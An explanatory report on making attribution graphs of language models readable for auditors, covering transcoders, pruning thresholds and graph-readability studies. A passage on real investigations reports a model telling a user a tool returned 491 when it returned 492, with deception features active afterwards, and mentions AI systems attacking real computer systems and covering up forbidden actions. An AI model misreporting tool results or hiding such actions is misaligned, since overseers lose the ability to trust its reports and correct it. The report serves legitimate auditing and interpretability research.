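# Making circuit diagrams of language models readable for human auditors

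## What a circuit diagram shows and what an auditor needs from it

A language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Producing each answer takes billions of arithmetic operations, and almost none of the numbers involved mean anything to a person on their own. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to describe these operations in terms people can follow. One product of this research is the circuit diagram, which shows which internal parts of the model contributed to one output and how they affected one another.

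So far, the readers of most circuit diagrams have been researchers, often the same ones who made them. In this report, an auditor is anyone who must reach and defend a conclusion about a model's behaviour, for instance that it misreported a figure by accident rather than on purpose. Auditors are in a harder position than researchers because they may never have seen the diagram before and may know little about how it was made.

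A capable model completes the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The answer alone is consistent with at least two explanations. The model may have got from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas to its capital. Or Dallas and Austin may have appeared together so often in the training text that the model links them directly, without using Texas. A circuit diagram can distinguish these explanations, because in the first case it should show a representation of Texas between the two cities.

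### Features and the replacement model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, mostly uses features rather than neurons in its diagrams, because a single neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. A feature is a unit of a language model's internal activity that tends to be active for one recognisable concept or role, and researchers usually have to train a second model to find it. Neurons, the more obvious parts to draw, are the units inside the model's MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons). These layers transform the information held at each token position, while the attention layers move information between positions.

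On the Dallas prompt, some features respond to Texas. Others, closer to the output, make a particular kind of next word more likely. Researchers name these after what they promote, as in "say a capital" and "say Austin".

The second model is a transcoder. It takes the same input as an MLP layer and is trained to reproduce that layer's output using only a small number of active features. Training balances a penalty for the gap between the real and reconstructed outputs against a penalty for feature activity. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the model at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This makes the circuits much simpler. Their largest transcoder, for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features.

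Replacing a model's MLP layers with the transcoder produces a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test excluded continuations that the original model predicted easily, so this figure understates how often the two models agree overall. Still, a replacement that disagrees with the original this often cannot explain a particular answer. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed, as a fixed correction. They also hold the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale the activity at each layer, at their values in the original model. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt.

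A stand-in model can produce the same output as the original model through a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. To find out whether the two models work the same way, someone has to intervene on the original by changing a feature's activity and checking whether the rest of the model responds as predicted.

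### Nodes, edges and weights

An attribution graph maps the local replacement model's computation for one prompt and one output. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible output tokens and the error nodes, which stand for the part of the computation that the transcoder failed to reproduce. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a reader can see that an error node mattered but not why. Each feature node represents a feature at one position in the text, so a feature active on two words has two nodes.

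The edges are direct effects. An edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the weight

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt and w(s → t) is the linear weight from source to target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Texas feature has activation 4 and a linear weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature. That edge has weight 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes another 1.5 and some third feature contributes −0.5, the "say Austin" feature receives 3 in total. It becomes active if 3 clears its threshold.

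Within the local replacement model, a feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges, because the construction has removed or frozen every nonlinear step between one feature and the next. An auditor can therefore calculate what share of a feature's input came from each source, but only for this prompt. On a prompt about France, the Texas feature's activation would be near zero and its edges would disappear, whatever the linear weights.

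Edges can be negative, which is easy to overlook in a drawing. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, they found basketball-related features with positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football". The model answered "basketball" partly because these features suppressed "football".

Each edge represents only a direct effect, so the influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" by way of Texas is a path of several edges that the reader has to piece together.

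Holding attention fixed also limits the graph, which shows the information that attention moved between positions but not why the model moved it. In one example in *Circuit Tracing*, the model is given the name of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and the N of its acronym, and completes the acronym with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by steering attention, which their method does not explain. Someone who read the graph literally would conclude that the model had largely ignored the word.

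### The full graph and the schematic

The term "circuit diagram" covers two drawings that look very different. The first is the full interactive graph. Even for a short prompt, the raw graph can have millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output, but it often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which is too many to take in at a glance. Anthropic's interface therefore lets the user hover over a node to see what it responds to, click through to its neighbours, and collect chosen nodes into a smaller graph.

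The other drawing is the schematic that appears in papers. It has a handful of boxes connected by arrows, with the prompt at the bottom and the answer at the top. For the Dallas prompt, it might have a box for Texas and a box for "say a capital", both with arrows into "say Austin". Each box is usually a supernode, a group of features that play the same role on the prompt.

People make the schematic by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping and found no method that could produce all the groupings they needed. They instead grouped features to suit each analysis, based partly on which aspect of a feature was "important for the claim we are making about the mechanism". That is a sensible way to illustrate a finding, but an auditor who sees only the schematic sees the graph after someone else has interpreted it. The full graph leaves the interpretation to the auditor but is nearly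 unreadable. Most of the difficulty in making circuit diagrams for auditors is in making the graph readable without interpreting it for them.

### The questions an auditor brings

How good a diagram is depends on what its reader needs to find out. Graph-drawing researchers recognized this long before attribution graphs existed. In 2006, Lee, Plaisant and colleagues complained in *Task Taxonomy for Graph Visualization* that few graph-drawing systems had been tested with real users, and that the existing tests could not be compared because their tasks were too specific to one field. They collected tasks from food webs, friendship networks, airline routes and earlier user studies, and broke each one into elementary operations such as finding a node, finding its neighbours and reading a value.

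Five questions cover much of what an auditor would want to learn from an attribution graph. Each has a counterpart in that taxonomy, though some counterparts are closer than others.

| Auditor's question | On the Dallas prompt | Graph-reading task |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered? | Did "Dallas" and "capital" both contribute to "Austin"? | Adjacency for direct effects, accessibility for indirect ones |
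| Is there an intermediate step? | Does the route from "Dallas" to "Austin" run through Texas features? | Path following |
| Do two routes compete? | Do other features push towards Houston? | Common connection, plus the sign of each edge |
| Is an expected cause absent? | Are there no Texas features at all? | Scanning the whole set of nodes |
| Do two prompts use the same mechanism? | With "Chicago" for "Dallas", does Illinois take the place of Texas? | Comparison of two graphs |

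Adjacency is the simplest task. The reader finds a node, finds what it connects to, and perhaps picks out the strongest link. Accessibility means finding everything reachable from a node in any number of steps, which the reader does by repeating the adjacency task. Most questions about inputs are of this second kind, because much of a prompt word's effect passes through intermediate features.

Path following seems to suit the question about intermediate steps, but it only partly answers it. Finding a path from "Dallas" through Texas to "Austin" does not prove that the answer depended on that path, since there may also be a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin". The dependence would be clear if the Texas features were the only connection between the two cities. In the taxonomy's terms, they would then be an articulation point, a node whose removal disconnects the graph. This is unlikely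 in a graph with tens of thousands of edges, so the auditor still has to ask how much of the effect went through Texas, which is a question about edge weights.

Competition between routes is awkward for a similar reason. In the taxonomy, a common-connection task is to find the nodes linked to every node in a given set, such as everyone who knows both John and Jack. Two routes that meet at an output have this shape whether they cooperate or compete. Ameisen and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one route carries the rough size of the sum, another carries its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. Two rival routes drawn with plain arrows could look much the same. The reader can distinguish the two cases only if the diagram shows the signs of the edges or gives the rival outputs separate nodes.

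Showing that something was not a cause is harder still. Lee and colleagues include a scanning task, in which the reader searches a set of nodes for one of a certain kind. The reader can stop on finding one, but has to check every node to answer "no". Even a perfect scan can't rule out a cause, because the feature may have been active but pruned from the diagram, its effect may be inside an error node, or it may have worked through attention, as "National" apparently did. Yet auditors often most want to establish that a cause was absent, for example that a protected characteristic played no part in a decision or that no intention to deceive lay behind a false statement.

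Lee and colleagues list comparing two graphs as a high-level task, with questions about what two food webs share, where they differ and whether any information is missing or conflicting. Their high-level tasks also include working out whether two nodes are really one entity and giving a group of nodes a meaningful name. Both of these tasks come up constantly in an attribution graph but only occasionally in a co-authorship network. The acronym graph, for example, had three features for the word "digital", which differed in the letter case and the contexts they responded to, but only the initial D mattered for that prompt.

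None of the taxonomy's example tasks involves adding up the positive and negative links into one node, although its scheme could express such a task. Readers of friendship networks and food webs seldom need to do this. In an attribution graph, the edges into a node represent contributions to that sum, so results from the older experiments on graph reading need some care when applied here.

### Readability and preference

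The readability of a circuit diagram is how accurately, quickly and easily a person can use it to answer a stated question, and how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Readability depends on the question because the same diagram can be excellent for tracing one path but useless for comparing two prompts.

Readers' accuracy can be measured only on questions that have a right answer. Lee and colleagues point out that some common tasks, such as finding clusters and anomalies, have no ground truth to check a reader against. A reader can check in the graph whether a path runs from "Dallas" to "Austin" through a Texas feature, but not whether the model understands geography. Even a reader who traces every edge correctly can draw a false conclusion about the model if the local replacement model reached the answer by a different mechanism from the original.

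Time and effort are separate measures, because a reader can finish a task quickly and still find it a strain. *Visualization Tasks for Unlabelled Graphs* (2025), another taxonomy of graph-reading tasks, rates the effort a task demands separately from the viewer's chance of success, for both small and large graphs. The ratings are educated guesses meant to help design later user studies. They also concern graphs without labels, whereas an auditor relies largely on labels to read a circuit diagram.

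Confidence matters more in an audit than in most graph-reading experiments, because an auditor who is wrong but certain will sign the report, while one who is wrong but unsure will probably ask for another test. A reader's confidence is calibrated if about 80 per cent of the answers they hold with 80 per cent confidence are correct.

Preference differs from all of these. People may like a diagram because it is tidy or because it resembles diagrams they already know. Their preference is worth recording, since auditors will avoid a tool they hate, but it describes their experience and cannot replace a count of right and wrong answers.

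### Attribution graphs in real investigations

The clearest documented case comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the report on capabilities and safety tests released with the model. In automated tests, when a software tool returned a wrong or surprising result, the model sometimes told the user that the tool had returned the expected one. In one episode, the tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Investigators first looked at the active features and found some related to bugs and some related to deception, which gave them reason to suspect a deliberate lie.

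Anthropic computed an attribution graph for the relevant output and found two competing routes. One ran from the tool's result through an "ends in 92" feature. The other ran from the user's question through an "ends in 91" feature, which was active because the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. The route from the question determined the output. Anthropic concluded that the model made the substitution because it attended to its own earlier computation, not because it intended to deceive, and published a schematic of the two routes.

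This is the sort of work an auditor would want from a circuit diagram. It turned a question about motive into one about competing routes and an absent cause, and the resulting picture is small enough to explain to an outsider. However, the account of the episode includes no intervention on either route, so the benign explanation rests on the graph and on Anthropic's reading of it. The graph also covers only the moment at which the model produced the number, and features for deception did become active on later tokens. The investigators also used an activation oracle, a copy of the model that they had trained to describe internal activity in words. For the token after "491", it described an assistant about to complete a deceptive response. Anthropic's overall reading is that the model inserted the number innocently and then registered that its report was misleading, but an auditor who looked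 only at the schematic would have missed the second part.

In a smaller example, from the August 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Isaac Kauvar used attribution graphs to compare two versions of a prompt and study how giving Claude 3.5 Haiku a persona changes its answer, and proposed that a particular subcircuit causes the change. The team asks readers to treat results in these updates like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting, so the example shows what people use the graphs to investigate more than it establishes an answer.

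In both cases the investigators worked for the company that built the model. Outsiders cannot trace Claude this way because the method needs access to the model's internals, but they can trace models whose weights are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for doing this and an interface on the website Neuronpedia where anyone can generate, annotate and share graphs, and test hypotheses by changing feature values. The first demonstrations used Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, which are far smaller than the models auditors are likely to worry about.

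### Where the method stands at the end of 2026

Attribution graphs came out of an ambitious research programme whose goals have since narrowed. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that Anthropic's team had historically aimed to understand models fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team had shifted towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could work on directly.

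This change may not be bad for auditors. Lindsey gives as one reason for it a series of incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Such incidents create a need for forensic investigation, root-cause analysis and "legible public communication about the causes of ...". A diagram that answers one question about one incident, and that an outsider can check, would be much more useful for this work than a complete map of the model.

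The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a newer Anthropic alternative to attribution graphs. It reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers without building a graph. According to the October 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, an improved version identifies the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did. On the Dallas prompt, a tool of this kind could show that Texas was represented halfway through the computation, which would be enough for some audits. But a list of concepts has no edges, so it would not show whether the answer depended on Texas or whether Texas was merely represented along the way.

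The nodes may change as well. Anthropic had already replaced the transcoder with a related model, called a crosscoder, for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the company Goodfire reported that a model's own neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely, contrary to the view that had led the field to use learned features. Ameisen and colleagues had noted that the rest of their procedure works with neurons as nodes. Such a graph would need no transcoder, but an auditor would still have to find a route through it.

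## How large a graph a person can read

Finding a route through a graph gets harder as the graph grows, and beyond some size most people fail. A circuit diagram for auditors has to stay below that size or show only part of the graph at once. Software can lay out graphs with millions of nodes, so in practice the size limit depends on what a person can read.

### The sizes researchers have tested

*Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 152 experiments in which people read node-link diagrams, which show nodes as points or boxes and edges as lines. Most of the graphs were small, with a median of 49.5 nodes and 73 edges. About 80 per cent of the studies used graphs of at most 100 nodes, and 74 per cent used graphs of at most 200 edges, though some of these studies also included larger graphs.

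Thirty-three studies used graphs of more than 200 nodes. In 23 of these, participants saw only part of the graph at a time, because they explored it interactively or because the software merged groups of nodes into single symbols. In other studies of huge graphs, participants gave only a general impression. In the study with the largest graphs, which had up to 113 million nodes, they rated how similar the graphs looked. These experiments show little about how much of a graph a person can follow in detail, especially as the papers often don't report how many nodes were on the screen.

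The studies did not establish 100 nodes as a limit. Their node counts bunched at 20, 50 and 100, which suggests that experimenters picked round numbers. Several of the survey's authors had run such experiments, and they said they had shrunk their graphs after a pilot mainly to keep the sessions short. Yoghourdjian and colleagues noticed that studies with detailed tasks tended to stop at about 200 nodes, but they attributed this to expert intuition and called for a controlled test.

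### The 2020 experiment

Some of the same researchers then ran a study, published as *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective* (Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues, 2020). They asked 22 people to find the shortest path between two highlighted nodes and report how many nodes lay between them. All had a background in computer science and had met this kind of problem before.

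The 42 graphs ranged from 25 to 175 nodes in steps of 25. They had densities of 2, 4 or 6 edges per node, with two graphs for each combination of size and density. The layout method was force-directed, which is common and tends to place connected nodes close together. Participants worked from a static picture and could not use the mouse to trace a path. They could answer "unsure" instead of guessing, and rated the difficulty of each task afterwards.

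At density 2, more than half of the answers were wrong or "unsure" on graphs of 100 nodes or more. This threshold fell to 75 nodes at density 4 and 50 nodes at density 6, so a limit on graph size should account for density as well as the number of nodes. Multiplying nodes by density puts the three thresholds at 200, 300 and 300 edges. This is only a rough rule of thumb, because the graph sizes increased in steps of 25 nodes.

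On graphs of 75 or more nodes at density 6, accuracy was about 17 per cent. Random guessing would have been as accurate, because the correct answers ranged from one to six.

Response times did not fully reflect this failure. At density 6, people took no longer on large graphs than on small ones, probably because they soon saw that the task was hopeless and chose "unsure". Without those answers, response times rose with graph size. Anyone who judges a circuit diagram by how fast people read it could therefore mistake giving up for efficient reading.

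### Mental effort and giving up

The experiment drew on cognitive load theory, which comes from research on education. The theory starts from the fact that people process information in a working memory of limited capacity. A traditional rule of thumb puts this capacity at about seven items. The theory divides the load on it into three kinds:

- Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the task itself. Working out whether "Austin" depended on Texas means keeping several features and their connections in mind, however good the drawing is.
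- Extraneous load comes from the presentation, such as edges that cross or labels that are far from their nodes.
- Germane load is the effort of building up knowledge that makes later tasks easier, such as learning what a "say a capital" feature does.

A better drawing can reduce the extraneous load but not the intrinsic load. Even a small graph can overload a reader. The 2018 survey cites an experiment in which Huang and colleagues attributed errors on a graph with 25 nodes and 98 edges to perceptual and cognitive overload.

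Yoghourdjian and colleagues measured load directly by recording participants' brain activity, pupil size and heart rate. On easy tasks, brain activity was mainly in regions that handle vision and space, as if people were judging the routes by eye. Hard tasks also involved regions associated with memory and decision-making, which fits a step-by-step search in which the person remembers the best path so far.

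Pupil size and most of the brain measures rose as the tasks became harder, then fell on the hardest ones. The researchers attribute the drop to people no longer trying. This analysis excluded "unsure" answers, so people who had apparently given up still reported a number as though they had found the path. This is worrying for an audit, because an auditor's answer might not show that they had stopped looking.

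The physiological evidence is weaker than the accuracy results. The brain recordings were noisy, and heart-rate variability did not show the same fall, perhaps because stress also affects it. Large graphs darkened the screen slightly, which makes pupils widen, but the darkening cannot explain why pupils shrank on the hardest tasks. The experiment did not measure confidence, so it is unclear whether these participants knew they were guessing.

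### Clutter matters more than the path

The researchers also combined accuracy, response time and rated difficulty into a hardness score for each of the 42 graphs, and tested which properties of the drawing predicted it.

Properties of the whole drawing predicted hardness best. The number of nodes, the number of edges, and a measure of how sharply edges crossed throughout the drawing each explained about 70 per cent of the variation. Crossings on the shortest paths themselves explained roughly half. The length and straightness of those paths were poor predictors on their own, but path length combined with the crossings in the whole drawing explained 84 per cent.

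An earlier experiment by Ware and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that the length and straightness of the path best predicted how long people took. Their graphs had only 42 nodes and few crossings, and people answered correctly 93 per cent of the time. Yoghourdjian and colleagues suggest that people found the path quickly in those graphs, so the time they took depended on its shape. In a harder graph, people have to examine many wrong paths before they settle on the right one, and the rest of the drawing slows them down.

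Auditors are usually in the second situation because they do not know in advance which route matters. Removing clutter elsewhere will help them more than straightening the route the diagram's maker thinks is important. But the analysis was exploratory, and because nodes, edges and crossings all increase together in larger graphs, it cannot show which of them causes the difficulty.

### How far an attribution graph exceeds the limit

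Suppose a pruned attribution graph of the size that Ameisen and colleagues describe has 300 nodes and 20,000 edges. Its density is

20,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 67 edges per node

This is 11 times the highest density in the 2020 experiment. The largest graph in that experiment had 175 nodes and 1,050 edges, so this one has about 19 times as many edges. Because the edges of an attribution graph never form a loop, 300 nodes can have at most 300 × 299 ÷ 2 = 44,850 edges, and this graph has almost half of them.

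These figures are realistic. *DifFRACT* (2026), a paper that builds attribution graphs for an image-generating model, gives the sizes of 86 graphs after pruning. Graphs that explain a feature on the image side of the model averaged 337 nodes and 20,713 edges, and those for the text side were larger. The graph with the fewest edges had 8,436. The pruning kept 80 per cent of node influence and 98 per cent of edge influence, the same thresholds that *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses to display the circuits of language models. The comparison is only approximate, because *DifFRACT* merges copies of a feature at different positions and prunes the image and text sides separately.

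| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median in the 2018 survey | 49.5 | 73 | 1.5 |
| Over half of answers fail, density 2 | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| Over half of answers fail, density 4 | 75 | 300 | 4 |
| Over half of answers fail, density 6 | 50 | 300 | 6 |
| Worked example of a pruned attribution graph | 300 | 20,000 | 67 |
| *DifFRACT*, image side (mean) | 337 | 20,713 | 61 |
| *DifFRACT*, text side (mean) | 473 | 55,381 | 117 |

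Stricter pruning can reduce the number of features to a readable level, but the edges need a separate limit. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, traced the small language model Gemma-2-2B and got about 585 features per graph at one pruning threshold but only 40 to 80 at a stricter one. Their Dallas graph had 42 features, which is within the range people can handle. However, 42 features can have up to 861 edges between them, nearly three times the number at which most participants failed on a 50-node graph.

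Hand-made schematics are much smaller. In 15 graphs that people had annotated for an open-source tracing tool, Patel and colleagues counted an average of 34 features per graph, sorted into between six and seven groups. Even with an arrow between every pair of groups, a schematic of seven groups would have only 21 arrows, far below any of these limits.

### Whether the limit applies to attribution graphs

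The 2020 experiment used undirected, unweighted graphs with unlabelled nodes. An attribution graph has directed, weighted edges and labelled nodes, and readers can usually click on it. Some of these differences should raise the limit on how large a graph a person can read, and others should lower it.

The task matters at least as much as the graph. *Developing and Evaluating Quilts for the Depiction of Large Layered Graphs* (Bae and Watson, 2025) describes an experiment, first published in 2011, whose graphs were directed and arranged in layers, as attribution graphs are. They had 50, 100 or 200 nodes. The 24 participants traced a route by clicking, and the software highlighted each valid step. With node-link diagrams they succeeded 92 per cent of the time, taking an average of 40 seconds on the 50-node graphs and 71 seconds on the 200-node graphs. Some of these graphs were dense. A graph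 with 200 nodes spread evenly over five layers, and half of the possible links between neighbouring layers, would have about 3,200 links, or 16 per node.

Bae and Watson accepted any path within a generous length limit, so extra links created more right answers. Doubling the density of links between neighbouring layers therefore made people faster and more accurate. This does not contradict the 2020 results, because someone who has to find the shortest path must rule out more possibilities with every extra link.

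An auditor's question is usually more like the second task. When almost half of the possible connections are present, some path from "Dallas" through Texas to "Austin" will nearly always exist, and the auditor has to compare it with the other paths to judge how much of the effect it carried. The looser limit applies only to finding a path.

Arranging a graph in layers probably helps readers somewhat. In Bae and Watson's node-link diagrams, success rose from 89 to 95 per cent when the same number of nodes was spread over 15 layers instead of five. But links that skipped a layer or ran backwards slowed people down, even though there was at most one of them for every four ordinary links. Links that skip layers are normal in an attribution graph, because a feature can affect any later layer directly. In a model with 18 layers, only 17 of the 153 pairs of layers are neighbours.

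Link directions and weights also make a graph harder to read. Abdelaal, Schiele and colleagues tested 150 people online with static directed graphs (*Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations*, 2022). One task was to decide whether a highlighted node had more incoming or outgoing links. People using node-link diagrams of only 50 nodes were right 72 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Those using adjacency matrices did somewhat better. The researchers had planned to use 500 nodes for this task but found it unrealistic without interaction.

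None of these experiments tested the harder job of weighing positive contributions against negative ones. In Abdelaal and colleagues' study, participants shown node-link diagrams of 500 nodes identified which of two graphs had more connections 88 per cent of the time, but few audits depend on overall comparisons like that.

Labels and interaction are the strongest reasons to expect a looser limit. An auditor can search for the word "Texas" and ignore features that are plainly irrelevant, whereas the nodes in these experiments had no meaningful names. Interaction can also hide everything except one node and its neighbours, but this helps less in a very dense graph. In the example with 20,000 edges, the average node has 133 connections, since each edge counts towards two nodes. These connections would fan out from a single point, which is much easier to read than a tangle, but the auditor would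 still need to sort them by weight and choose a cutoff.

Auditors may also lack the computing background of the 2020 participants, which would lower the limit. But those participants worked through 45 graphs, including three for practice, in a session designed to last less than two hours, while an auditor can spend a whole day on one graph. More time should help with a methodical search, but it does not enlarge working memory, and auditors may still be tempted to give up, only later.

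A sensible starting limit for a static circuit diagram is about 50 nodes and 100 edges. At the lowest density, most answers failed on graphs twice this size, and experimenters have usually chosen sizes close to this limit. It is an estimate from other kinds of graph, and only a test with attribution graphs could confirm it. It allows about seven times as many nodes as a typical schematic has boxes. A diagram could use the extra nodes to show the rival routes and doubtful features that a schematic leaves out, so that the auditor can judge them.

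## Cutting the graph without losing the cause

Reducing an attribution graph to about 50 nodes discards most of it. Pruning usually preserves a strong, simple cause. It is less reliable when many weak nodes combine to produce the effect, and it cannot recover a cause that the graph never contained.

### How pruning works

Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes first and then the edges. The graph below, with invented weights, shows the steps. Its six nodes are the words "Dallas" and "capital", features for Texas, Houston and "say Austin", and the output "Austin".

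| From | To | Weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | Texas | 4 | 1.00 |
| "Dallas" | Houston | 2 | 1.00 |
| Texas | "say Austin" | 12 | 0.60 |
| "capital" | "say Austin" | 5 | 0.25 |
| Houston | "say Austin" | −3 | 0.15 |
| "say Austin" | Output | 8 | 0.80 |
| "Dallas" | Output | 2 | 0.20 |

The last column shows the result of the first step, in which the software ignores the minus signs and divides each weight by the total going into the same target. The "say Austin" feature receives 12, 5 and −3, which count as 20 in total, so the Houston feature's share is 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15.

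The next step is to calculate each node's influence on the output. A path's strength is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output. "Dallas" has three such paths: the direct edge, the path through Texas and the path through Houston.

0.20 + (1.00 × 0.60 × 0.80) + (1.00 × 0.15 × 0.80) = 0.20 + 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.80

A real graph has far too many paths to list, so the software puts the shares in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A contains the paths of one edge, A² the paths of two edges, and so on. The sum of all of them is

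B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. One matrix inversion therefore gives the influence of every node on every other. If the graph has several possible output tokens, the software averages a node's influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

The software then ranks the nodes and keeps them from the top until their combined influence reaches a threshold.

| Node | Influence on the output | Running total |
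|---|---|---|
| "say Austin" | 0.80 | 33% |
| "Dallas" | 0.80 | 67% |
| Texas | 0.48 | 87% |
| "capital" | 0.20 | 95% |
| Houston | 0.12 | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.95, the Texas feature survives even though it has no direct edge to the output. The Houston feature is lost.

The software prunes the edges last. It scores each edge by multiplying the edge's share of the target's input by the target's influence, then keeps the highest-scoring edges until their combined score reaches a second threshold, normally 0.98 of the total. Here it keeps all five remaining edges, because even the weakest, from "Dallas" directly to the output, has more than 8 per cent of the total score.

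The visible edges in the pruned graph add up to 17, but the real input to "say Austin" was 12 + 5 − 3 = 14. The graph no longer shows any negative input, and Texas's apparent share of the total, by absolute value, has risen from 60 to 71 per cent. *DifFRACT* reports this kind of discrepancy in its own graphs as an error, which is good practice for an audit too.

The result can also depend on how the rule treats the node that crosses the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the Texas feature takes the running total from 67 to 87 per cent. The pseudocode in *Circuit Tracing* keeps nodes only while the total is at or below the threshold, so it would cut Texas. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps the smallest set of nodes that reaches the threshold, so it would keep Texas. One borderline node rarely matters this much in a graph of hundreds, but it might be the one the auditor is asking about.

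Decent evidence supports ranking nodes by influence. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn and measured how much the model's output changed. Influence predicted the change better than a feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did. For the effects of features on one another, the rank correlation between influence and the measured effects was 0.72. That correlation is high enough to help decide which features to look at first, but not to rule out any particular feature that the software cut.

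### Thresholds and the graphs they produce

The default thresholds are 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges. Ameisen and colleagues call this choice arbitrary, and made it by hand to balance keeping important paths against getting a manageable graph. With these settings, the number of nodes typically falls by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500, for a loss of about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. They measure that loss with a completeness score, which runs from 0 to 1. For one prompt about an invented acronym, they published the results at four thresholds:

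| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by only 0.04. Cutting it from 55 to 27 lowers completeness by 0.12, even though far fewer nodes are removed, because each remaining node matters more.

The same threshold can produce graphs of very different sizes, so a threshold means little unless the size of the resulting graph is also given. At a threshold of 0.7, the acronym graph had only 27 nodes, while Patel and colleagues got graphs of about 585 features from Gemma-2-2B. They had to use a threshold of 0.4 to get smaller graphs, with 40 to 80 features.

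The transcoder probably accounts for some of this difference. Patel and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, and these tend to repeat a concept across layers. When Ameisen and colleagues used per-layer transcoders on the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they found a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder merged them all into features in the first layer. The merged version is much easier to read, but it is less faithful if the original model builds up the concept step by step.

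In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations recommend using a transcoder with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the extra features. They found that neither a very sparse transcoder nor heavy pruning gave the best small graphs on its own.

Even a threshold of 0.4 preserved the main cause in the one test that measured this. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, in which the model has to identify a state or country before naming its capital. After pruning, 99 of the graphs still had at least one feature for that intermediate step. Suppressing these features made the correct answer less likely, so they contributed to it. But the intermediate step in such a prompt is about as strong and easy to recognise as a cause can be, so the result is little evidence that pruning preserves subtler ones.

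Some features are cut before pruning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces back from only the 7,500 most influential features, because larger graphs fit poorly in memory. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *circuit-tracer*, their description of the open-source tracing library, that the number of active features grows in proportion to prompt length. At roughly 100 active features per token, a 75-token prompt would already reach the cap, so in an audit of a long transcript, the cap could remove more than the pruning threshold does.

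Keeping 80 per cent of the influence also does not guarantee that the remaining features could produce 80 per cent of the behaviour. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) tested this more directly in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* by running models with only the selected features of a cross-layer transcoder. The task was to complete a sentence with the correct name from a choice of two, and they measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name survived. A score of 0 matches the preference on a corrupted prompt, and a score of 1 matches that of the full model. With their best selection method, Gemma-2-2B scored 0.34 with 50 features, 0.40 with 100 and 0.55 with 200.

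These scores varied enormously between prompts, and the method ranks features differently from the standard pruning algorithm. Removing features from a running model is also a harsher test than leaving them out of a diagram. Even so, a 50-node diagram may show the main route well and still omit most of what the model needed to give its answer.

### What the scores tell an auditor

Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph accounts for. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) gives clear definitions of both:

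- The completeness score looks at each node separately. It is the fraction of a node's incoming influence that comes from nodes other than error nodes, averaged over all nodes, with more weight on those that influence the output more.
- The replacement score looks at whole paths. It is the fraction of the influence from the input tokens to the output that passes through no error node.

Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph by counting the removed nodes as errors too. In the six-node example, the two words have a combined influence of 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00 on the output. The path through the Houston feature carries 0.12 of this, so cutting the feature reduces the replacement score from 1.00 to 0.88.

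The replacement score is usually lower than the completeness score, because one error node on a path disqualifies the whole path. If features account for 80 per cent of the influence at each of three steps, only about half of it (0.8³ = 0.51) gets through all three without meeting an error node, and the share is smaller on longer paths. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got completeness scores of 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with per-layer ones, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

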